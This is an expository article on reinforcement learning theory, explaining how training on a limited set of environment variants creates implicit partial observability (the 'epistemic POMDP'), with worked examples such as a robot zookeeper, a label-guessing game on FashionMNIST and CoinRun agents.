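# Partial observability induced by training across many environment variants

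## Decision processes, hidden state and environment variants

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers usually train it on a limited set of variants of an environment, such as a few hundred levels of a game or a range of friction values in a simulator, and expect it to handle variants it wasn't trained on. Such an agent often cannot tell which variant it is in, even when it can see everything around it. The decision problem then behaves as if part of the state were hidden, and the best way to act may involve memory, randomness or deliberately searching for information.

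*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to feed otters. After training in a set of zoos, the robot must find and enter the otter enclosure in a new one. It can peek through the habitat windows until it spots otters, which works with 95% probability in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map that unambiguously identifies the enclosure. In the training zoos the map is the better guide, because a robot that sees the same few maps repeatedly can learn to read them all perfectly. An algorithm that searches for the best behaviour in those zoos will therefore produce a robot that follows the map. But the robot may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to peek.

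A robot that has trained in only a few zoos can do better in a new one by looking through windows, as if it had no map, than by following a fixed rule from map to enclosure. This is puzzling because the map gives the full state of the problem, and a fixed rule should be unbeatable when nothing is hidden. Looking through windows is also only the second-best strategy in every zoo where the robot trained.

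### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a sequential decision problem in which the agent can see the full current state. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to the next state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that the effects of the agent's actions may be very uncertain, but the agent always knows its current state. The process is called Markov because transitions and rewards depend only on the present state and action, so earlier states carry no further information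 about what comes next.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its general form it maps the history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode, to a probability distribution over actions. Such a policy is history-dependent. A memoryless policy is the special case that uses only the current observation, which in an MDP is the current state. Policies of either kind can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each input, or stochastic, with an element of chance. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

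J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the run continues after each step, because the expected undiscounted reward then equals the discounted sum.

In any finite MDP with discounted reward, some deterministic memoryless policy, which looks only at the current state, is optimal from every starting state. This is a classical theorem, and Kaelbling and colleagues credit its proof to Howard. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, explains that the result is surprising because such a policy does at least as well as any policy that randomises or uses the whole history.

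The reason is visible in the equation for the best attainable return. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state s. Then

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Everything inside the brackets depends on s and a alone. An agent that takes the maximising action in each state achieves V(s) everywhere, and it makes no difference how the agent got there. (If episodes have a fixed length, the number of steps left matters too, and has to count as part of the state.) Memory does no harm in an MDP, but it brings no gain.

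*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives a maze seen from above as an example of a fully observed task. The agent sees the whole maze, and the optimal policy takes the next step on the shortest path to the goal, whatever happened before. The zookeeper's problem has the same form once the map counts as part of the state. But the theorem is about the best policy for an MDP, and the robot has to find a policy from a small sample of zoos. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the sample will work well in other zoos.

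### Hidden state and belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to an MDP a set of observations and an observation function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observation o after action a leads to state s′. Transitions and rewards still depend on the true state, but the agent receives only the observation. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the missing information to two sources. Several states may produce the same sensor reading, as when a robot in a corridor passes identical doors, and a noisy sensor may produce different readings in the same state.

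An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the states given the history. After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over previous states s gives the probability of each possible new state after the action. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in the new state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

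Spaan's smallest example has two states and a sensor that is right 80% of the time. Suppose the state stays the same throughout the episode and the agent starts with even odds. One reading in favour of state 1 raises its probability to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. A second raises it to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. The third reading favours state 2. An agent that started again from even odds and used only this reading would put the probability of state 1 at 0.2. An agent that kept its belief would put it at 0.8, because the new reading cancels one of the two earlier ones and leaves one in favour of state 1. The two agents therefore have good reason to act differently after the same third observation.

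A second example, which Spaan takes from a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues, shows how much this can reduce reward. Two states look identical to the agent. In the first, action a₁ moves the agent to the second state and earns a reward of 1; in the second, action a₂ moves it back and also earns 1. The wrong action leaves the agent where it is and earns −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could see the state would have a return of 10. Because the observation never changes, a deterministic memoryless policy must always repeat the same action. At best, it earns 1 on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing between the actions by coin toss raises the expected return to 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, which gives a return of at least 8 even if the first move is wrong.

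So the theorem for MDPs does not carry over to observations. Memory can improve on every memoryless policy, and among memoryless policies a random one can beat all the deterministic ones. The theorem does hold for beliefs, however. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so once the agent has it, past actions and observations add no information about the current state. The beliefs are then the states of a new MDP, and an optimal policy for the POMDP is a mapping from beliefs to actions. But the agent needs to know T and O to compute the belief, and the new MDP has a continuum of states, which makes an exact solution practical only for small problems.

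The POMDP also accounts for peeking. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model treats actions that gather information like any others. Every action may change the state, increase or decrease reward, and reveal something, and an optimal policy considers all three effects. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, so it should stop only if the answer is worth more than the delay. Looking through habitat windows likewise makes sense for a robot that does not know where the otters are. Peeking is odd in the zookeeper's case because the zookeeper has a map that shows where they are.

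### Contexts, training and test

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced a model for families of environments. In their version, a contextual MDP is a collection of MDPs with the same states and actions, one for each value of a context c that stays constant during an episode. Their main example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or location. The site does not observe these attributes and has to infer the type of visitor from the pages the visitor opens.

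Ghosh and colleagues write the same idea as a single MDP whose state includes the context, as s = (c, s′). Here s′ is the part of the state that changes from step to step, rather than the next state. For the zookeeper, c would be the zoo together with its map, and s′ the robot's position. Since no transition leads from one context to another, the state space splits into unconnected pieces, one for each variant. Hallak and colleagues had rejected this form for that reason, and thought that separate transition functions made a more compact model. The merged form is still useful because, if the agent sees all of s, the family of variants is one ordinary MDP, and some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for every variant.

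Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a contextual MDP without specifying whether the agent sees c, so it may be an MDP or a POMDP. They also add a distribution p(c) for sampling each episode's context. Hallak and colleagues had not used such a distribution and allowed an adversary to choose the contexts.

What varies from one context to the next differs between environments:

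- Appearance. In the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, the context determines the colours of objects and the camera angle, while the task itself stays the same.
- Layout. Procgen, a suite of video games, generates each level from a random seed, and the seed plays the role of the context. In its maze game, different seeds give different mazes.
- Physics. The contexts in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) set quantities such as gravity or friction. They change the transitions and leave the reward function alone.

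The reward can also vary, and the policy then usually needs some indication of the current goal. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues list, 42 vary the starting state (which includes the layout), 29 vary the appearance, and only 19 vary the dynamics. They explain that it is easier to change the layout or appearance of a simulated scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics.

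To measure how well a policy copes with new variants, researchers choose a set of training contexts, C_train, and a set of test contexts, C_test. Let R(π, C) be the average return of policy π over contexts from the set C, weighted by p(c). The generalisation gap is the difference

Gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

In the standard Procgen protocol, the policy trains on 200 levels randomly sampled from the full distribution and is tested on that full distribution. In other cases the training and test environments differ in kind, as when a robot trains in a simulator and then works in the physical world. Ghosh and colleagues mainly address the first situation, where the only problem is that the sample is small. They model the agent's remaining uncertainty as a hidden state, in what they call an epistemic POMDP.

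Kirk and colleagues call the test zero-shot if the policy gets no further training on the test variants and no data from them in advance. The policy may still depend on history, which lets it adapt to a variant within an episode, but it cannot carry anything over from one test episode to the next. This matters for the zookeeper, which has only one visit to find the otters.

A policy with a small gap can still perform badly. A robot that walks into an enclosure at random, for example, has no gap. Suppose that finding the otters counts as a return of 1, and that the map-reading robot succeeds in every training zoo and in 80% of new ones. Its gap is 0.2. The peeking robot succeeds 95% of the time everywhere, so its gap is zero and its test return is higher. Now suppose more training zoos raise the map-reader's success in new zoos to 97%. Its gap of 0.03 is still larger than the peeking robot's,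 but it now has the higher test return. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap alongside test return, not in place of it, to break ties or where users need assurance that performance will not drop after training.

Developers commonly train on a family of variants in two ways. Domain randomisation redraws a simulator's parameters for every episode, in the hope that a policy that copes with the whole range will also cope with the real environment. Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new task from experience of that task.

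## Two ways a variant can be hidden from a policy

A policy trained on a family of variants can fail to recognise the one it faces for two reasons. The first is that the context may be missing from its observations. A walking robot's camera does not measure the friction of the floor, for example, so two floors can look the same until the robot moves. The second is that the observations may include the context, but the policy has trained on too few examples to interpret it. The robot zookeeper, for example, can see a map of its zoo but cannot read it until it has trained in enough zoos.

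When the context is missing, the agent faces a POMDP from the start of training. Episodes that initially look the same require different actions, so training can teach the policy to use its memory. An unreadable context doesn't create this ambiguity during training, and the zookeeper becomes uncertain only when it enters a new zoo.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, make a similar distinction between meta-reinforcement learning and the epistemic POMDP. In meta-reinforcement learning, the environment is a distribution over tasks, specified in advance, so they call uncertainty about the current task "inherent". In the epistemic POMDP, there is one true environment and the agent has limited data about it, so the uncertainty is "purely epistemic". They conclude that meta-reinforcement learning methods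 must be modified to solve an epistemic POMDP. Those methods train on a distribution of tasks, which in an epistemic POMDP someone must first construct from environments that the data do not rule out.

The two distinctions do not match exactly. Robots trained in simulation are an example. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models a simulator as a set of MDPs with different values for quantities such as friction, and assumes that one of them matches the real world. The agent can collect unlimited data from every MDP in the set and still not know which one is real. Friction is missing from the agent's observations, but the uncertainty is also epistemic, because the real floor has a single friction value that an engineer could measure.

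### Models with a missing context

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, define a latent MDP as a set of M MDPs that share their states and actions. Each MDP m has its own transition function T_m, reward distribution R_m and distribution over starting states. Every episode begins with a random draw that selects MDP m with probability w_m. The agent then acts in that MDP for H steps without knowing which one it is. Its goal is a single policy π that maximises the average return over all the MDPs:

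Σ w_m E_m[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ]

The policy may use the full history of states, actions and rewards. If the agent knows the parameters of all M MDPs, it can replace the history with a belief b(m) about which of them it is in, and update that belief after each step:

b_new(m) ∝ b(m) · T_m(s′ | s, a) · R_m(r | s, a)

This is Bayes' rule again, with ∝ standing for the rescaling. It is simpler than the general POMDP update because the agent sees the state and the hidden variable never changes.

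In the worst case, an exact solution is still as hard to compute as for POMDPs in general. Memoryless policies are easier to describe but can be much worse. Kwon and colleagues note that the best of them achieves at least 1/M of the optimal return, where M is the number of variants, so with a hundred variants the guarantee is 1%. If the variants are equally likely and rewards are never negative, the agent can guarantee this fraction by always acting as if it were in the variant with the highest attainable return. It will be right in one episode out of M on average, and no policy can average more than that highest return.

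Other researchers had already studied this model under different names. Kwon and colleagues list "hidden-model MDP" and "concurrent MDP" among these names, and Chen and colleagues treat "multi-model MDP" as another synonym. The earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, including a 2021 paper by Steimle and colleagues, deals with planning, where every model's parameters are known and the difficulty is computing a good policy. Kwon and colleagues study an agent that also has to learn the parameters.

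A latent MDP is a finite set of MDPs that need not resemble each other. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) instead model families of related tasks, such as swinging bats of different weights and lengths. Their hidden-parameter MDP is a tuple {S, A, Θ, T, R, γ, P_Θ}. A parameter vector θ is drawn from the prior P_Θ at the start of each task and stays fixed throughout the task. The transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ) depends on θ, but the reward function is the same for every task, since the goal is always to swing the bat well. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris describe the model as a type of POMDP with the stronger assumptions that each task is an ordinary MDP once θ is known and that the hidden state has no dynamics.

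The parameter vector also lets an agent transfer experience between tasks. In Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's implementation, the change in each state variable is a weighted sum of functions of the state, plus noise. Only the weights differ between tasks, so an agent can learn the functions from many bats and then needs to estimate just a few weights for a new one.

The contextual MDP becomes a model of this sort when the agent does not observe the context, the case Hallak and colleagues analysed. Without a distribution over contexts, they have no average return to maximise, so they compare the agent with one that knows the context and acts optimally from the first step. They mention that, if a prior is available, the agent could instead be compared with the optimal policy for the resulting POMDP, as Kwon and colleagues do.

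Later papers use these terms more loosely. In the hidden-parameter MDP of *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the parameter also affects rewards and may change during an episode. The unobserved context in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) can also change from step to step. A changing context is harder to infer than a constant one because evidence from earlier in the episode goes out of date.

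### When hiding the variant costs reward

Not knowing the variant reduces the return only if the best action differs between variants. The size of the loss then depends on whether interaction can reveal the variant early enough for the agent to use the information.

In cartpole, the variant makes no difference to the best action. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris varied the pole's mass and length, and noted that the optimal policy stays the same, since the cart should move left if the pole is falling to the left. The agent could still tell the poles apart. Their model, fitted to data from seven combinations of mass and length, estimated the hidden parameters from 50 observed steps. Its mean squared error for the pole's angular acceleration was about a sixth of that of a model that pooled the data from all the poles.

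Changing the background colour in a video game is harmless for the same reason, since the best move does not depend on it. A policy may still fail when the colour changes because its neural network has learned to respond to colour, but it has all the information it needs. If colour happened to correlate with the best action in the training levels, however, an agent that has seen only those levels cannot rule out that colour matters.

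The comparison therefore has to cover every environment that fits the agent's training data, not just the true one. Ghosh and colleagues state that if one policy is optimal in all of these environments, the agent can follow it without knowing which environment is real. They also prove that a policy that is optimal in many of them, but not all, can still perform poorly in new variants.

Friction changes the best action, because a gait that suits a dry floor may cause a fall on ice. To tell the floors apart, the robot needs experience that differs between them. Kwon and colleagues call a set of MDPs δ-strongly separated if, for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state and reward differ by a total of at least δ between any two MDPs. The agent then learns something about the variant from every action. Chen and colleagues use a much weaker condition, which requires a difference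 at only one state and action for each pair of MDPs. The agent may therefore have to reach that state and try that action to distinguish the pair.

Without separation, the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of variants. Kwon and colleagues prove this with an example that works like a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one variant. All other sequences provide no information, so the agent can only guess.

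Interaction may also reveal the variant too late. Kwon and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm can infer the variant if episodes are long enough. The required length grows as 1/δ⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the separation δ multiplies it by about 16. This length is sufficient, but an agent may need fewer steps in practice.

The length of an episode can determine whether a policy should find out which variant it is in. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be on a dry floor or an icy one. A slow gait earns 0.2 per step and feels the same on both. A fast gait earns 1 per step on the dry floor and −5 on ice, and a single step of it reveals which floor the robot is on. That step earns −2 on average. The robot can then choose the better gait and earn 1 or 0.2 per step, which averages 0.6. Over 20 steps, testing the floor earns 9.4 on average, compared with 4 for walking slowly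 throughout. Over six steps, testing earns 1 on average, compared with 1.2 for walking slowly, so the robot does better not to test.

For episodes too short to identify the context, Hallak and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the best worst-case performance across contexts, which in the example would mean always walking slowly. They add that finding this policy is intractable in their setting, because the context determines all the transition probabilities at once.

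An unseen maze, viewed from above, is a context that an agent trained on only a few mazes cannot read. Misreading it matters because the best route differs from maze to maze. The agent can discover its mistake by walking into a wall it took for an opening. If wrong turns only waste time, it can then try another way, but if the maze contains traps, one wrong turn may end the attempt. A deterministic memoryless policy cannot recover in either case, since it will make the same wrong turn whenever it returns to the same place. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the best policy may act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in mazes where it is less confident.

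### What more training variants can change

When an agent sees a new maze x in full, the distribution p(y | x, D) describes its uncertainty about the correct first move y, where D is the training data. As D grows to cover more mazes, this distribution should concentrate on the correct move, provided the agent's model can represent the right rule. In the limit, the agent has nothing left to discover by trial and error and can treat the maze as an ordinary MDP.

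If all floors look the same at the start, the robot's initial belief in floor type m is w_m, the proportion of floors of that type. Training on more floors can improve its estimate of w_m, but it does not let the robot see the friction of the current floor. If half of all floors are icy, a robot that has trained on a million floors should still assign ice a probability of one half before its first step. Only a new source of information, such as a friction sensor, would change this initial probability.

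In the 20-step example, a robot that knew the floor in advance would earn 12 on average, 2.6 more than the best policy without that knowledge. Training longer does not reduce this average loss per episode. Hallak and colleagues point out that, in general, an agent must lose something in every new episode until it identifies the context, so its total loss relative to an agent that knows the context grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

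Training still helps when the context is missing, because the robot has to know how each kind of floor behaves before it can recognise one. A robot trained on three floors cannot see which floor it is on, and it also doesn't know how a fourth would respond to its steps. Training on more floors would solve the second problem. Kwon and colleagues show that if the agent learns the true variant at the end of each training episode, the number of episodes it needs grows only polynomially, even without separation. But the resulting policy must still infer the variant from its history every time it acts.

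### The CoinRun agents

More training variants do not always help with an unreadable context either, because the choice of variants also matters. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, a character earns a reward by reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin elsewhere. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they often ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

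The coin is visible on the screen, so the observation includes its position. The training data don't determine whether the reward is for reaching the coin or for reaching the right-hand end, because the coin was at that end in every training level. The two goals call for different actions only when the coin is somewhere else.

Playing the game may never reveal which reward is correct. The character moves the same way under both candidate rewards, so only the reward term R_m, not the transition term T_m, can change the agent's belief. A policy that receives only the screen image has no access to R_m. An agent that could observe its reward might run to the end, notice that it had earned nothing, and go back for the coin if there was time. Thousands of extra levels with the coin at the end would add no evidence, since they all fit both rewards, but a level with the coin elsewhere would distinguish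 them.

However, uncertainty about the reward does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. An agent that allowed for both possibilities could usually take a short detour to collect the coin and then continue to the end. Standard training gives an agent no incentive to learn this, because running to the right already earns the full reward in every training level.

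## Why limited training makes an observed environment partially observed

A limited set of training variants does not determine how the environment behaves in all the others. The two possible rewards in CoinRun are one example. Ghosh and colleagues derive partial observability from this uncertainty, beginning with a guessing game in which the only unknowns are the labels of new images.

### Repeated guesses at one image

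FashionMNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, each with one of ten labels such as T-shirt, coat or bag. Ghosh and colleagues turned it into a reinforcement learning problem. In each episode the agent receives one image and guesses its label. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent must guess again, for up to 20 steps. Each image is a variant of the environment. Since the agent sees the whole image and the image determines the label, the game is an MDP, and the optimal policy gives the correct label on the first guess.

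An agent was trained on 10,000 images with DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the return of each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. The network's estimates for a given image don't change after training, so the agent makes the same guess every time it sees that image. If the guess is wrong, the agent repeats it until the episode ends.

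Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two modified versions that make the same first guess. After an error, one version guesses at random, and the other tries the remaining labels in order of how likely it considers them. All three performed equally well on the training images, but both modified agents earned higher returns than the DQN agent on test images.

A rough calculation, ignoring discounting, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the first guess is right for 80% of new images. The DQN agent repeats its first guess, so it loses 20 on each of the remaining images, for an average return of −4. An agent that guesses at random among all ten labels after its first error loses an average of about 8.8 on those images, for an average return of −1.8. An agent that eliminates labels makes at most nine wrong guesses. It loses an average of 5 on those images even if it tries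 the other nine labels in random order, for an average return of −1. To match that, the DQN agent's first guess would have to be right for 95% of new images.

The contrast is starker without a step limit. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), a doctoral thesis by a co-author of the paper, describes a similar game with pictures of animals. A deterministic agent that misclassifies a picture will never get it right, whereas an agent that guesses completely at random eventually will.

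Ghosh and colleagues designed the two modified agents by hand, so their experiment shows that better policies exist, but not that a training algorithm would find them. In an MDP, some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal, but other policies may be optimal too. The elimination agent, for example, is optimal on the training images because its first guess is always right. Ghosh and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that the optimal policy for an MDP is always deterministic and memoryless, and that any method that models the problem as an MDP will inevitably produce deterministic behaviour. The elimination agent and the DQN agent earn the same return in training, so what an agent does after an error on a new image depends on details of the algorithm that the training reward does not control.

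### From limited data to a hidden environment

Ghosh and colleagues' explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The training data are consistent with several environments.
2. At test time, the agent acts in one of these environments without knowing which.
3. That environment stays the same throughout the episode.
4. The agent's expected test return is therefore its return in a POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the environment.

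In the guessing game, an environment is a rule that assigns a label to every possible image. Many rules correctly label all 10,000 training images but disagree about other images. The agent has to guess the true rule's label without knowing which rule is the true one.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a decision problem by giving the agent a prior P(M), the probability of each environment M before training. The agent uses the training data D to update the prior to a posterior P(M | D). It can usually practise in its training contexts without limit, so D represents the environment's transitions and rewards in those contexts, and the posterior represents uncertainty about how the environment behaves in other contexts.

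The resulting problem is the epistemic POMDP. Each episode begins with a random draw of an environment M from P(M | D). The agent then acts in M until the episode ends, without learning which environment it is. Formally, the epistemic POMDP is the tuple

M_po = (S_po, O_po, A, T_po, r_po, ρ_po, γ)

with these parts:

- A state in S_po is a pair (M, s), where s is the current state within environment M.
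- The observation is s, so O_po is the ordinary state space S.
- The starting distribution is ρ_po(M, s₀) = P(M | D) · ρ_M(s₀).
- The transition rule is T_po((M′, s′) | (M, s), a) = δ(M′ = M) · T_M(s′ | s, a).
- The reward is r_po((M, s), a) = r_M(s, a).

The actions A and the discount factor γ are the same as in the original problem. The factor δ(M′ = M) equals 1 if the environment is unchanged and 0 otherwise, so the environment cannot change during an episode. The rest of the transition rule is the same as in M.

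In this definition, the agent's observation does not include the reward. This omission makes no difference in the guessing game, because the agent can tell that a guess was wrong when the episode continues. It would matter in CoinRun, where the candidate environments differ only in their rewards. Ni and colleagues, who apply the epistemic POMDP to learning from fixed datasets, include past rewards in the history that the policy receives.

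### Proposition 5.1

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the epistemic POMDP measures generalisation exactly, provided the prior is well specified. Their Proposition 5.1 assumes that the true environment M is a draw from the prior P(M) and that the training data D come from M. Then, for any policy π,

J_po(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ]

The left-hand side is the return of π in the epistemic POMDP. The right-hand side is its expected return in the true environment, given the training data.

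The proof is short. Consider an episode of the epistemic POMDP in which the initial draw selects M. The environment remains M until the end, the states and rewards follow T_M and r_M, and the policy sees the same states as it would see in M. The expected return of that episode is therefore J_M(π). The draw selects M with probability P(M | D), so averaging over all draws gives

J_po(π) = Σ P(M | D) · J_M(π)

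This sum is the expected value of J_M(π) given D. The proof holds for policies with or without memory. Since the two sides are equal for every policy, the policy with the highest return in the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected test return. Ghosh and colleagues call this policy Bayes-optimal.

Suppose 60% of the posterior probability falls on rules that label a new image a T-shirt, and 40% on rules that label it a coat. An agent that always guesses "T-shirt" earns 0 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, for an expected return of −8. An agent that tries "T-shirt" and then "coat" has an expected return of −0.4.

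Changing the guess after an error helps only because the environment stays fixed. If the game drew a new labelling rule at every step, the agent could learn nothing from an error about the next step, and the best policy would be to keep guessing "T-shirt", with an expected return of about −0.7. A developer who averaged over the candidate rules at every step would get an ordinary MDP, and would expect the repeating agent to score about −0.7 when its expected test return is −8. Ghosh and colleagues warn that any MDP model built from limited data can fail like this, even if it includes estimates of uncertainty.

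Ni and colleagues avoid this error in their algorithm, which trains an agent inside learned models of an environment. They draw one model at the start of each simulated run and keep it until the run ends. An older family of methods switches between models at every step, which makes it harder for the agent to benefit from working out which model it is in.

### Whole environments and single contexts

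The hidden variable M is easy to confuse with the context. Ghosh and colleagues stress in a footnote that when the true environment is a contextual MDP, each sampled environment is an entire contextual MDP with many contexts. In the guessing game, M is a labelling rule for all images, and the context is the image x. Both are drawn in each episode, and the agent sees x but not M.

In the robot zookeeper example, M likewise stands for one possible way of reading every map, not for a single zoo. Ghosh and colleagues' training method also follows this definition, because each of its approximate posterior samples is a set of training levels.

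Later authors have used "epistemic POMDP" differently. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) uses the term for the problem a policy faces when it cannot observe the context c, with (s, c) as the hidden state. In one of its examples, c is either +1 or −1 and multiplies the agent's action, so the same motor command has opposite effects in the two contexts. This is a latent MDP, because the agent would not know at the start of an episode which way its motors turn, however much it had trained. It would fit Ghosh and colleagues' definition of an epistemic POMDP if there were one true robot and the agent's data did not determine the direction of its motors.

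No single memoryless policy can make progress in both of these contexts. The paper's solution is to infer c from the agent's recent experience and pass it to the policy.

### Why ordinary classification hides the problem

An image classifier also learns from limited data, and several labelling rules will fit its training set. Classifiers still generalise well without any special treatment of this uncertainty, because they make only one guess per image. Let p(y | x, D) be the posterior probability that image x has label y, given the training data D. Guessing y earns an expected reward of −(1 − p(y | x, D)), so the best choice is the most probable label. Randomising among labels can't improve on this, and memory doesn't help because there is no second step.

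Ghosh and colleagues treat one-step classification as the same game with a discount factor of 0, so that only the first reward counts. A deterministic memoryless policy is then optimal, even though the true labelling rule is just as uncertain. The same classifier performs poorly when it has further attempts.

An agent may also need to account for its uncertainty when it has only one guess. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and 0.3 for declining to answer. If the most likely label has a probability of 0.6, guessing has an average penalty of 0.4, so the agent should decline. But the agent knows the label of every training image, so declining is never worthwhile during training and the agent won't learn to do it. The zookeeper's choice between the map and the windows is of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues mention both the sequential nature of reinforcement learning and its "non-uniform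 reward structure" as sources of difficulty.

This limits the contrast they draw with supervised learning to standard classification, in which every error is equally bad and the classifier must answer. A medical classifier that can refer difficult scans to a doctor also needs an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Reinforcement learning adds actions that can reveal information during the episode and affect how much uncertainty the agent faces later.

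### When several environments remain possible

If the training set were exhaustive, the data would not be consistent with several environments. Rahme imagines such a set, with every picture of every animal from every angle and in all lighting conditions.

With less data, uncertainty varies from image to image. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an image involves no partial observability if all the labelling rules in the posterior agree on its label. An agent may therefore be uncertain about ankle boots that look like sneakers but certain about trousers.

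How much the agent can learn from the training images also depends on its prior. A rule that fits those images could assign any labels to the others. If the prior gave all these rules equal weight, the agent would learn nothing about the next image from 10,000 labelled ones. To learn anything, it needs a prior that favours rules that label similar images alike. A neural network has no explicit prior of this kind. Its architecture and training procedure make some rules more likely than others, but it is hard to say what probabilities they imply.

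More accurate networks would reduce the loss from repeated errors. In the rough calculation above, raising first-guess accuracy from 80% to 95% improved the DQN agent's average return as much as switching to elimination did. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that better networks make errors less common but note that the error rate on new images will not fall to zero. At 95% accuracy, elimination would still raise the average return from −1 to −0.25 if the agent tried the remaining labels in random order. Improving the network and changing how the policy acts after an error are therefore separate remedies that a developer can combine.

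### One true environment

The epistemic POMDP draws a new environment for every episode, whereas the real world contains only one. FashionMNIST, for example, has a single set of correct labels. This difference does not change the expected return of one test episode, which is all that Proposition 5.1 covers, but it does affect the combined results of many episodes.

Suppose a robot has to sort parcels by a symbol that never appeared in training, and its posterior gives equal weight to two meanings. If the robot always uses one of them, it will sort half the parcels correctly on average in the epistemic POMDP, because each episode draws the meaning afresh. In the real environment the meaning is fixed, so the robot will sort either all the parcels correctly or none. Its expected success rate is 50% in both cases, but no test in the real environment would produce that result. Testing more parcels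 would not bring the result closer to 50%, because they all depend on the same unknown meaning.

A robot that could carry memory between parcels would need only one mistake to learn what the symbol means. The epistemic POMDP leaves out this possibility because Ghosh and colleagues measure performance on a single test episode. Over a long deployment, an agent would have more reason to spend time gathering information, since it could use that information in later episodes.

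The partial observability lies in the agent's knowledge, not in the single true environment. Someone who knew the correct labelling rule could write down a deterministic memoryless policy that was optimal for every image, and the agent could follow it without an extra sensor. Ghosh and colleagues accept this, emphasising that the context stays fully observed and that the agent is uncertain about how the environment will behave in that context. In one version of their abstract, they refer more cautiously to "a kind of implicit partial observability".

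Two agents in the same environment can therefore face different epistemic POMDPs. If one trained on ten times as many images as the other, its posterior will usually be narrower, and it will have less to gain from elimination. A developer can't tell whether an agent needs memory by examining the environment alone, because that also depends on the agent's training.

### How much depends on the prior

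Proposition 5.1 is nearly true by definition. The epistemic POMDP draws its environments from the posterior, and the expected test return is an average over the same posterior, so a policy's expected return in the POMDP must equal its expected test return. The proposition is useful because it lets Ghosh and colleagues apply known results about POMDPs to generalisation, such as the fact that the best policy usually needs memory. It does not show that real training algorithms fail for this reason, which would require experiments.

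The equality also depends on the true environment being drawn from the agent's prior. If the prior is wrong, the policy that is best in the epistemic POMDP may not be best in the real environment. Suppose the zookeeper's prior implies that it will read 98% of new maps correctly, but it actually reads only 80% correctly. It will then choose the map over the windows, which work 95% of the time, and succeed 15 percentage points less often than it could have.

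In the guessing game, however, eliminating wrong guesses is better than repeating the same guess, whatever the prior. Both agents earn 0 if the first guess is right, but if it is wrong, the eliminating agent loses at most 9 and the repeating agent loses 20. The eliminating agent changes its guess only after an error, so its strategy doesn't lower its reward when the first guess is right, and it doesn't need to know how likely an error is. The zookeeper does need to know this, because peeking gives up the chance of a perfect result from the map. A well-specified prior therefore matters most when protecting against one possible environment lowers the reward in another.

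The proposition also requires the training data to come from the true environment. When a robot trains in simulation, its experience is evidence about the real floor only if the prior links the simulator to the real world.

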